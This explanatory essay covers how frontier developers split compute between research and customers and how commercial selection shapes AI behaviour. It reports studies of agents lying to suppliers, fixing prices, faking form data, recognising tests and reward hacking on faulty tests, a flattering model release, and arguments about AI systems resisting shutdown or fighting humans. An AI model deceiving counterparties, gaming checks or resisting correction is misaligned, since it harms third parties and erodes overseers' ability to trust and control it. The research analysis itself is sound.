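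Hood said that Microsoft had sold the GPUs in some of its largest contracts for their entire useful life, and Microsoft writes off servers over six years. It can't take those chips back if research becomes more profitable, so it can only choose how to use chips that it hasn't yet promised to anyone.

Chips that Microsoft rents out can also be used for AI research. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion of business that customers had contracted for but Microsoft had not yet delivered. If OpenAI keeps using about half of its compute for R&D, a good part of what Microsoft rents out will go to OpenAI's research. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so it gets some of what that research earns as well as the rent.

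### SpaceX rents to a stronger rival

SpaceX went further and rented out an entire data centre to a direct competitor. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, along with part of the newer Colossus 2. SpaceX's AI lab could use roughly 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 was about half of its computing power.

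Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which cites CNBC's report on SpaceX's prospectus. That is $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. If the whole payment were for Colossus 1, it would come to about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, while one-year contracts for H100s cost $2.10 to $2.70 an hour. The true rate is lower because the deal includes some of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI suspected that Anthropic was still paying a large premium. Very few other places could have offered so much working capacity at once.

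SpaceX could have used those chips to improve Grok. Renting them out showed that it expected its own research on them to be worth less than the rent, even though the deal also strengthens a competitor. It seems to have been a good trade, since SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company in October, and Parekh credits its AI business.

SpaceX had other reasons to want the deal. It was about to sell shares to the public in June, and a large, steady tenant makes a new AI business more attractive to investors. It was also expanding Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, making it much bigger than the older site it was giving up. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can take the chips back if its own research starts to look more valuable.

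AI research across the whole field may have lost very little. If Anthropic uses Colossus 1 the way it used its compute in the first half of the year, more than half of it will still go to R&D. As in the simple rental market, the chips went to the bidder who expected to earn the most from them, in this case another AI developer.

### Google, Amazon and Meta

At the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equivalent to around five million H100s, of which perhaps four million were already running. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outsiders and sells Google's Gemini models to businesses. Google DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as the systems that choose what people see on Google's services. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind uses about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in total, including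 the compute that serves its models to customers, with a range of 1 million to 2.5 million.

Google has a leading AI lab but uses well over half of its compute for other things. It is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers. Anthropic has committed about $115 billion to Google Cloud and another $161 billion to five-year leases of Google-designed chips through the chip company Broadcom. Google therefore earns money from a rival's research as a supplier, and can also profit from it as a shareholder in Anthropic.

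Amazon is closer to a company that only rents out compute. It runs a campus in Indiana for Anthropic that held chips equal to about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and the draft of Anthropic's filing included $110 billion of commitments to Amazon's cloud. Amazon also has its own AI models, but Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute they get. Like Google, Amazon has invested in Anthropic. Its behaviour is consistent with thinking that Anthropic will get more out of an extra chip than Amazon's own researchers would, although Amazon also wants a large customer to prove that its own chips work.

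Meta had little business renting chips to outsiders in 2025, so research there competed for compute mostly with advertising. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads that people see on Instagram and Facebook, run on the same kind of chips. They used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025, according to outside estimates. These systems have a proven effect on how long people stay on the apps, so the opportunity cost of research at Meta is fairly high.

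Meta moved toward research anyway. It set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, offered researchers enormous pay, and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". When its own chips weren't enough, it signed large contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. When a company pays the market price for extra chips, as SpaceX has also tried to do, that is a clearer sign that it expects research to be worth at least the rent than when it reassigns chips it already has. But Meta was trying to catch up, and it may have wanted some of this compute to recruit researchers, who consider how many chips they would get when choosing an employer.

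### How much compute could still move

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were working by then if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. Epoch AI's later estimates for the five best-supplied developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX) add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the working total if installation takes three months and 51% if it takes six.

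The rest goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommender systems, image and video generation, robotics, biology and many other uses. Some of this is already AI research, but probably not much of it is on frontier models.

If the five leading developers used half of their compute for R&D, as OpenAI did, that would be about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, or 19% of the world's 16 million. They could double their R&D compute if they stopped serving customers. If every AI chip in the world went to their research, they would have about five times as much.

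Moving every chip in the world into AI research would increase research compute fivefold, but this could happen only once, and the developers would lose all their revenue. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that pace it grows fivefold in about eighteen months, so the move would give research the extra compute only about that much sooner. A more plausible shift, from half of the leading developers' compute to three quarters, would speed things up by less than five months.

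These figures cover all R&D compute. The AIs doing the research may use only a small part of it, so a developer could run many times more of them by taking compute from experiments instead of from customers. Whether that would help depends on how much they need the experiments.

Developers can also get more compute by outbidding other buyers for new chips, and they have mostly done this. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the world's capacity has been growing 2.6-fold. If their compute grows as fast as their spending, the two will have about 24% by the end of 2026.

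Epoch AI gives an example in which two developers together hold 20% of the world's AI compute. If their compute quadrupled each year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and the industry would have to more than double it every year for the developers' compute to keep quadrupling. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already making the whole economy grow much faster. Otherwise, a developer that wanted its research compute to keep growing at the old rate would have to start using compute that now serves its customers.

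## How the pressure to earn shapes what AI systems aim at

A developer that loses its customers loses much of the money it needs for chips, so commercial pressure affects how AI systems behave as well as where they work. Owners tend to keep, copy and further train the systems that earn more, and to drop the others. This selection pressure might produce honest, careful workers, or workers that seem honest and careful while somebody is checking.

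### Four routes from revenue to behaviour

Revenue can affect AI systems' behaviour in four ways. Developers train their systems on the kinds of work that customers pay for. Customers choose among the finished systems, which determines which ones are used most but doesn't change any of them. Owners run more copies of the systems that earn the most, and developers can use records of successful work to train the next version. Finally, an operator (the business that puts a system to work) can instruct it to maximise profit.

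An instruction takes effect at once and lasts until the operator deletes it, whereas a habit from training is present in every copy of the system. So if a system lies to a supplier after its operator told it to make as much money as possible, we can't conclude that it would lie in another job.

GDPx, a benchmark from SemiAnalysis, is one guide to which work developers have reason to train for. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe how the firm worked with 14 data suppliers to write 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, chip design, trading and recursive self-improvement. They deliberately left out government and real estate, because they expect AI's impact to be very uneven and think many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. If a developer trained its models to do well on these tasks, they would get better at trading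 sooner than at processing housing benefits. They would also get better at AI research, which the benchmark includes as one more valuable kind of work.

### Training models on whatever wins

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a developer trains a model to win over an audience. The study had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign messages for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

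A model wrote two messages about each product, candidate or story, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou trained the model in two ways. The simpler method used the message most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each message. Each job had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o checked the results for false claims and other harmful content.

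The trained models usually won more often. The best result in sales was 56.3% of contests against the untrained model, where 50% would be a tie. Real people also preferred the pitches from Llama's text-feedback version, in 520 of 925 comparisons. Here is how often each problem appeared before and after training with text feedback:

| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
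| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

Nine of the ten figures got worse, seven of them by no more than two percentage points. Disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's posts but fell by more than a quarter in Llama's, even though Llama's posts also became more popular. Competing for attention therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful.

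The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* makes the trade-off between success and honesty look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3-point gain misrepresented products only 5.7% more often. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rises in disinformation and populism from Qwen. After the simpler training, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products 57% more often but won only 50.1% of contests, so the extra dishonesty brought almost no advantage.

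The experiment shows that a developer can make a model less honest without rewarding dishonesty directly. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful and rewarded only what the audience preferred. But GPT-4o mini is a crude substitute for the public, and larger models with more safety training might behave differently.

### OpenAI's flattering model

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so heavily that users began posting examples of it praising obviously bad ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

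In a post on May 2, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Together with other changes, this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had told the company before the release that the model felt slightly off, but users in small trials seemed to like it, so the company released it.

Users' complaints helped to end the flattery that their clicks had helped to create. The complaints worked quickly because the flattery was easy to spot and funny to share. If the model had been only slightly too encouraging about people's business plans, users might have kept approving of its answers for months.

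### Agents told to make money

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, studies the effect of a direct instruction to earn. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. The company tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end. Researchers have built similar tests around online shops and a supermarket, and *AutoVend* (2026) notes that these tests judge the seller mainly by its total financial result.

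Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares the models' earnings and conduct. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure, or if its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. Andon Labs also runs an "arena" where several agents compete at the same location.

| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Conduct in the solo and arena tests |
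|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

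In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged roughly that much. In another, it told a new supplier that it was already getting a discount its current supplier had refused, and the new supplier matched the price.

GPT-6 Astra earned the most and didn't lie, so dishonesty isn't necessary for success. But a year of the test costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. After those fees, Astra is only about $380 ahead of Sol, which is well within the uncertainty in Astra's score. An operator that cared only about profit would have no clear reason to choose the honest model.

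Opus 5.5 may just be worse at this business than Opus 5. It earned less even when it ran the only machine, where refusing to fix prices can't have made a difference because there were no competitors to collude with.

Conduct also varies a lot between models from the same developer. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate prices. In Andon Labs' other simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Agents did not always keep the agreements they proposed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

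Some of these agents may have behaved differently because they suspected a test. Fable 5.2, which came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, remembered details from the benchmark's paper, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it assumed this was part of the test, and it was often right. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its score might be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop, and another model's lies might likewise be a poor guide to how that model would behave in one.

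In November 2026, Andon Labs tried real businesses instead. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* had AI agents think up their own companies and compete for profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each ran five companies for 77 hours, with $1,000 per company. All fifteen lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models.

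Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost $203 per company. Neon lost the most, $256, and its conduct was also the worst that Faisal reports. It twice entered made-up birth dates on forms, which Fable refused to do, and promised customers things it didn't yet have.

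The honest models did better here, but an owner who copied the winner would be copying a system that sold nothing. Over a year, Fable's customers might have been worth far more than Astra's savings. So the kind of system that selection favours depends heavily on how long owners wait before comparing results, and 77 hours is a very short time for a new business.

### When a cheat passes the test

In most jobs, an AI system sees a sign that somebody accepted its work, not a bank balance. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how agents respond when they see that a colleague's cheating was accepted. The study ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all using released models with fixed weights.

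Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Cheating meant writing code specifically to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents working alone with GPT-5.6 Luna cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents got that sentence with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when agents got an empty record without it.

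Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents who cheated after seeing it wrote their own code instead of copying the teammate's word for word.

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer read the code, it approved only one cheat out of 172, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. This may be because an agent can learn a working method from a rejected cheat as well as from an accepted one.

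Warnings from honest agents helped more, especially before anyone had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody warned them. That number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. The agents could see their neighbours' work without any labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

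Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception in the study, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The same model invented prices to get discounts from suppliers, so a system's honesty about code isn't a reliable guide to its honesty in business.

None of these agents earned anything, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. But if a customer paid only for code that passed all the tests, the cheating agents would be paid in full and Opus 5.5, which never cheated, would get nothing. An owner who then ran more copies of the highest-earning agents would end up running mostly agents that cheat.

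### What buyers can check

There is a good case that markets should discourage this behaviour. A business that hires an agent to write software wants software that works. If the agent cheats on the tests, the business finds the faults later, pays somebody to fix them and hires a different agent next time. Large customers sign long contracts and talk to each other, so a reputation for dishonesty could cost a developer far more than a few cheats would earn. A system that ignores instructions is hardly worth renting. Competition should therefore reward reliable, obedient workers, as it has with most tools.

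OpenAI quickly withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, which fits this argument. Developers also have a strong incentive to build models that a bank or hospital would trust, since those customers can pay a lot.

Sometimes the victim is someone other than the customer. In the vending-machine tests, agents lied to suppliers and fixed prices with competitors, and the owner kept any extra profit. An owner could want an agent that is completely honest with its employer and ruthless with everybody else. Obedience can make this worse, because an obedient agent will follow an instruction to put profit first. Laws and lawsuits can penalize the owner for such conduct, but only if someone outside the company finds out.

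Even when dishonesty hurts customers, they can only respond to it if they notice it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation keeps falling as compute and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verification depends on people's time and experience. They argue that AI caught on first in chat, pictures and short pieces of code because people could judge the output in seconds. For longer and more important jobs, checking becomes the scarce resource.

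Catalini and colleagues call the most worrying category the "Runaway Risk Zone", where work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A company can profit from using unchecked AI there, because it gets the savings while much of the harm falls on others or appears later. The company's AI agents may meet every measurable target and still fail to do what anyone wanted. The researchers call this result "counterfeit utility".

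Suppose a thorough AI contract review costs $10 in compute, and one that skips half the clauses costs $7. Competition pushes prices down to cost, so customers who can't tell the two apart choose the cheaper one. Now suppose that customers who discover the missing clauses can claim $40 from the seller. If customers discover 5% of the bad reviews, the cheaper seller expects to pay out $2 per review, which is still less than the $3 it saves. The thorough seller can charge less only if customers discover more than 7.5% of the bad reviews.

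A customer can make bad reviews unprofitable by spot-checking one in ten. If each check costs $6, this adds an average of 60 cents per review. But if each check takes $200 of a lawyer's time, it adds $20 per review, twice the cost of the review itself. Larger refunds would let the customer check fewer reviews, provided the seller can afford to pay them.

Some buyers can check the work easily. When Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the staff already knew what good work looked like. A small business that hires an AI accountant because it has no accountant will find it much harder to judge the results.

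Catalini and colleagues don't expect AI checkers to solve the problem, because an AI system and its AI auditor may share the same blind spots. Vaid's reviewer did much better than this would suggest, catching 171 of 172 cheats, but its job was fairly easy because it could read the code. An AI system would probably find it harder to judge whether a business strategy or research programme was wise.

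*Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes a basic point about incentives that doesn't depend on its formal model: a buyer can't reward a difference in quality that neither it nor anyone it trusts can detect. The rest of the paper is open to criticism. In *Import AI 447*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suspected that it contained AI-written theory, wondered if it was "theory slop", and thought some of the economics was there more for show than to support the argument. The introduction is also grander than it needs to be.

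Buyers' demand for reliable workers therefore improves conduct most where mistakes show up quickly and harm the buyer. Catalini and colleagues propose ways to extend this effect, such as tools that make an agent's actions easier to inspect and laws that hold companies liable for unchecked work.

### Selection among copies

Shulman (2010) considered a more extreme version of selection in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, two years after his debate with Hanson. He asked which emulations would dominate a competitive market. Owners would keep making copies until an emulation earned just enough to pay for its hardware, as in Hanson's wage formula. Even a small advantage could then decide which emulations stayed in business.

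Suppose hardware rents for $4 an hour and an ordinary emulation earns $4 an hour. A rival that is 5% more productive earns $4.20. Its owner can offer $4.10 for the hardware and still make a profit, but at that rent the ordinary emulation loses money.

Shulman thought competition would favour groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, which he called superorganisms. An owner could save an emulation when it was most alert, make a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. He thought this might raise productivity severalfold on jobs of less than an hour, but an emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape. The owner could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best as templates for the next generation, and delete the rest.

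Current AI systems already work much like this. A developer can start any number of copies from the same saved weights and stop each one when its job is done, without having to find a system willing to be stopped. So the largest advantage Shulman described is available to every developer, and it gives none of them a reason to select for loyalty to a group of copies.

Shulman expected competition to force owners to adopt changes that made an emulation more productive, even if the changes risked altering its values. National laws might not prevent this, because a country that banned such changes could fall behind one that allowed them. But he also thought identical copies would be easier to trust, since an owner could test one exhaustively and then run a million more. He advised shaping the first emulations carefully, before competition could change them much.

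Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued more broadly in the 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems are subject to natural selection. Natural selection requires variation, inherited traits, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build many different ones, base new systems on old ones, and deploy some far more widely than others. Hendrycks expected competition between companies and between militaries to favour systems that replace people, deceive others and gain power.

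The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is closer to domestication. People bred dogs partly for docility, and developers can likewise choose obedient systems even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced and competed without human supervision could be very dangerous.

This reply is strong for traits that developers can see but weaker for other traits, because breeders also get traits they didn't intend. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces got dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, a developer that selects systems for passing tests could get systems that are merely good at passing tests. The contract-review example shows how this could happen without anybody wanting it.

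Selection by customers alone may also be too slow to matter much. Suppose a system starts with 1% of the market, and each month its sales grow 5% faster than those of its only rival. It would take about eight years to overtake the rival, but developers usually replace their models within months. For now, what developers choose to train the next model on probably matters more than the gradual spread of whichever system earns slightly more. This would change if systems could spend their earnings on running more copies of themselves.

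### Would an AI researcher come to want AI research?

A system that its owner assigns to AI research for a year might only be following instructions. It might instead do the research as a means to something else, such as a high score or more compute. Or it might have come to value better AI for its own sake.

The three would usually look the same but would differ when something changed. Suppose the owner cancels a promising experiment and moves the system to billing complaints. A system that followed instructions would start on the complaints. One that aimed for a high score would try to score well on complaints, perhaps by closing them without solving them. One that valued AI research might keep asking to go back, or secretly use spare compute to finish the experiment.

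Ordinary training doesn't clearly distinguish between these motives. If a developer rewards a system whenever it makes a model train faster, the reward is the same whether the system was obeying, chasing the reward or enjoying the work. The developer could separate the motives better by also rewarding the system for stopping when told to and for reporting failed ideas.

There seems to be no direct evidence that any AI system has come to value AI research for its own sake. There is much better evidence that systems learn to seek high scores. Vaid cites several studies in which models that learned to cheat on some tasks in training went on to cheat on unrelated ones. Habits can clearly spread from one kind of work to another, and if developers train an AI researcher on measured results, it might well learn to chase them. That differs from caring about research, because a system that wanted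 a good benchmark score would be willing to fake an experiment, while one that wanted better AI would have a reason not to.

Vaid's own results show how easily a temporary effect could be mistaken for a lasting aim. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Most of the effect disappeared with the conversation because the model itself had not changed. Similarly, an agent that talks enthusiastically about research after a week on a project may only be continuing the style of its notes.

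A lasting preference could still reach later systems through training data. In the 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues prompted a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained another copy of the same base model on the lists. The second model became fonder of owls, although the lists never mentioned them. If AI systems doing research write much of the training data for their successors, some of their preferences might pass on in the same way. The effect didn't carry over between models built on different bases, so a new generation trained from scratch might not inherit those preferences.

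Commercial pressure would probably work against a strong preference for research. An owner gets more value from a system it can move between research and customers as prices change, and it would notice if the system did billing work badly or kept returning to research. A weak preference is harder to notice, especially in a system that only does research, which would want to do its assigned work anyway. The buyer of that system's work is mostly the developer itself, because developers' terms stop rivals from hiring their models for competing research. The developer can easily check whether a training run got faster, but it is much harder to tell whether the system proposed a project because it was the best use of the compute.

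An AI system can also aim to make AI better without aiming to improve itself. When it helps train its successor, the result is usually a different model, and its owner may then switch the old one off. A system that cared about its own survival might therefore have reason to do the work badly.

Researchers could test whether a system really prefers AI research by offering it a choice between research and other jobs with equal rewards, and varying the wording and order of the options. They could see how much reward it gives up to do research, and whether it works equally hard when the research would make AI cheaper to run but no more capable. They could also cancel the research halfway through. A system that recognises the experiment might give the answers it thinks the researchers want, so a good test would have to look like ordinary work, which Andon Labs evidently didn't achieve with Fable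 5.2.

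## If AI systems sold their own labour

A preference for research would matter much more in an AI system that could choose its own employer. AI workers today can't, because their owners decide what they do. A system that sold its own labour would sign its own contracts, keep what it earned and pay for its own chips.

### Four legal positions

In 2008, Hanson listed four ways the law might treat emulations. A country could ban them, though he expected a large black market because cheap workers would be so valuable. It could let their creators own them. Emulations could also be free but either rent their hardware or owe money for it.

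| Legal position | Who keeps the pay left over after hardware costs | What happens when pay no longer covers those costs |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal | Whoever is hiding the worker | That person switches it off |
| Owned | The owner | The owner switches it off or gives it another job |
| Renting | The worker | The landlord evicts it once its savings run out |
| In debt | The worker, after repaying the lender | The lender repossesses the hardware |

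Hanson thought his forecasts didn't depend much on which position was most common. If a chip rents for $4 an hour and the worker running on it earns $4.20, ownership of the worker determines only who gets the remaining 20 cents. If the worker earns $10, the remainder is $6 an hour, or about $53,000 a year for a copy that never stops working.

In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson uses this gap to argue against a minimum wage for emulations. He quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who traced Russian serfdom mainly to the 16th century, when new land made labour scarce. Landowners then gained a lot by making peasants serfs, whereas in crowded medieval Europe a free peasant had cost little more than a serf. Likewise, if an emulation costs $10 a year to run and the going wage is $100, anyone who secretly copies one gains $90 a year. Hanson would let wages fall until this kind of theft was no longer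 profitable.

AI workers are owned by default, without anyone having to steal them. Scarce chips also limit how much a system would gain from being free to sell its own labour. If it earned $10 an hour and paid $8 to rent a chip, it would keep $2, and the chip's owner would still get most of the money.

### On the edge of eviction

Shulman's *"Evicting" brain emulations*, a follow-up to his first reply to Hanson, considers emulations that are free but have no savings. Competition pushes their pay down to about the cost of their hardware. They can't afford thousands of hours of study, so an investor pays for one emulation to learn a new skill, copies it many times and keeps the profit. The trained copies then bid more for hardware than anyone without the skill.

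In Shulman's example, millions of copies of a programmer called Alice work in one of Google's server farms. A new programming language replaces the one they know, and copies of Bob, who has learned it, offer to do the work for less. Suppose each Alice earned $4.10 an hour and paid $4 in rent. After a year of non-stop work, she would have saved $876. If the Bobs push her pay down to $3.60, her savings would cover the gap between her pay and her rent for about 91 days.

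Shulman doubted that the Alices would accept their fate without resisting. They could use politics or violence to take money from the people who had it, and many other emulations facing the same fate might help them. He concluded that owners would probably lose their property unless they could reliably make emulations accept their end. But anyone with that much control could also use an obedient workforce to take over the world.

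Problems would arise well short of a revolt. A worker that expects to lose its hardware next week has little reason to worry that a customer will discover next month that it cheated. It also has a reason to take gambles with long odds, since losing would leave it little worse off. In the earlier contract-review example, the threat of a $40 claim could keep a seller honest, but a worker with $5 in savings couldn't pay it.

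Hanson replied that people in poor societies had often accepted early death and vast inequality, mostly without totalitarian rule. As precautions, he suggested that landlords could track and disable hardware, introduce better workers gradually, and train copies of the same emulation for different jobs so that some would always survive. Other copies of the same mind could also own the hardware and carry out evictions.

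Landlords might also have to promise workers a retirement. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, suggested running retired workers at a thousandth of their normal speed, which would cut a $4 hourly rent to 0.4 cents. Alice's $876 would then last 25 years, but she would experience only about nine days, the same amount the money would buy at full speed.

Much of Shulman's argument depends on the human fear of death, which emulations would inherit. Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First* that even this fear might fade, because he expected selection to favour workers who saw the end of a copy as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party. A trained AI system needn't have the fear at all, and switching off one copy leaves its weights intact. But a system with an unfinished goal could still have a strong reason to avoid being switched off.

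### The case against owning the workers

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, want the law to let advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for harm. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* summarises their economic case, which concerns systems that can do what people do, including making long-term plans, but sometimes pursue goals people don't want.

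They compare AI ownership to slavery, serfdom and other unfree labour. One study they cite found that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by 39% to 86% and its GDP by nearly 18%. But they accept that owners often made a great deal of money from such systems while everyone else became poorer, so owners can't be expected to free their workers voluntarily.

They argue that workers who can't keep what they produce have little reason to work hard. That is convincing for serfs, but developers set much of an AI system's effort through training. Developers who can measure good work can reward it in training without paying the system. Where they can't, customers would also have trouble knowing when to pay a bonus. Letting the system keep its earnings would help most when good work takes years to show, because by then the developer would have replaced the model and couldn't train it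 on the result. Even then, earnings would motivate the system only if it wanted something money could buy.

They also argue that unfree workers don't innovate, because their owners take the discoveries, and that slaveholders in the American South resisted labour-saving technology. This is the weakest of the four points when applied to AI. Company-owned AI systems have already made major discoveries in mathematics, and Anthropic spends more of its compute on R&D than on serving customers. A developer might still suppress an idea that would make its own product worthless.

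The argument about misallocation is much stronger. Salib and Goldstein doubt that OpenAI would let its best models work as researchers for Anthropic, and developers' terms do restrict competing research. In the earlier example, an AI researcher's hour was worth $50 to a rival and $30 to its own developer. A free system would take the $50. Society might gain less than the $20 difference, since some of the rival's profit might come from taking the developer's customers. Salib and Goldstein add that unpaid workers can't see from wages where they are most useful, but this matters less, because their owners can see the prices and reassign the workers.

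Finally, courts can't hold an AI system to a contract or make it pay for harm, so the law can influence it only through a person or company. Salib and Goldstein think this will work badly once systems act without supervision. But fining an AI system would deter it only if it had money to lose, and competition could leave a free system with almost none. Courts would also have to decide which copies were liable. In 1994 Hanson suggested making every copy liable for the others and letting them buy insurance. Without something like that, victims would probably do better suing a large developer.

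The economist Bryan Caplan drew the opposite conclusion about emulations in a 2016 exchange with Hanson. He expected owners to choose docile people to copy, test a few dozen copies under extreme threats to see how much they could do, and then demand the same from all the rest. He described this as slavery, but didn't think emulations would be conscious. One reader, Peter McCluskey, objected that very fast workers would be hard to supervise. If the owner checked on them once a day, the workers might experience three or four years between visits, about as long as the longest sea voyages of past centuries.

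AI developers could reduce that problem by using equally fast AI monitors, if the monitors were reliable. They can also train AI systems to be docile, rather than having to look for docile people. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, raises the possibility that owners will select AI minds that enjoy slave-like conditions. Such a system wouldn't need wages to work hard, which removes much of the economic case for freeing it, though many people would find this arrangement more disturbing.

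### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that economic rights would also make violent conflict less likely. A company that owns a system whose goals overlap 40% with its own would prefer a replacement with an 80% overlap. The system therefore expects its owner to switch it off or retrain it, and has a reason to resist. The owner knows this, so it has another reason to act first.

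Suppose people and an AI system each get 3 if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's sensible choice leaves both worse off.

Salib and Goldstein don't think a promise never to attack would keep the peace, because if one side broke it there might be nobody left to sue. They propose many small exchanges instead, such as computing time for a cancer treatment. If future trade is worth another 4 to each side, lasting peace is worth 7 to each, while a surprise attack is still worth 5 to the attacker. But if one side expects the other to attack, it still does better by attacking, since it gets 1 instead of nothing. So trade gives both sides a reason to keep the peace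 only if each trusts the other to do the same.

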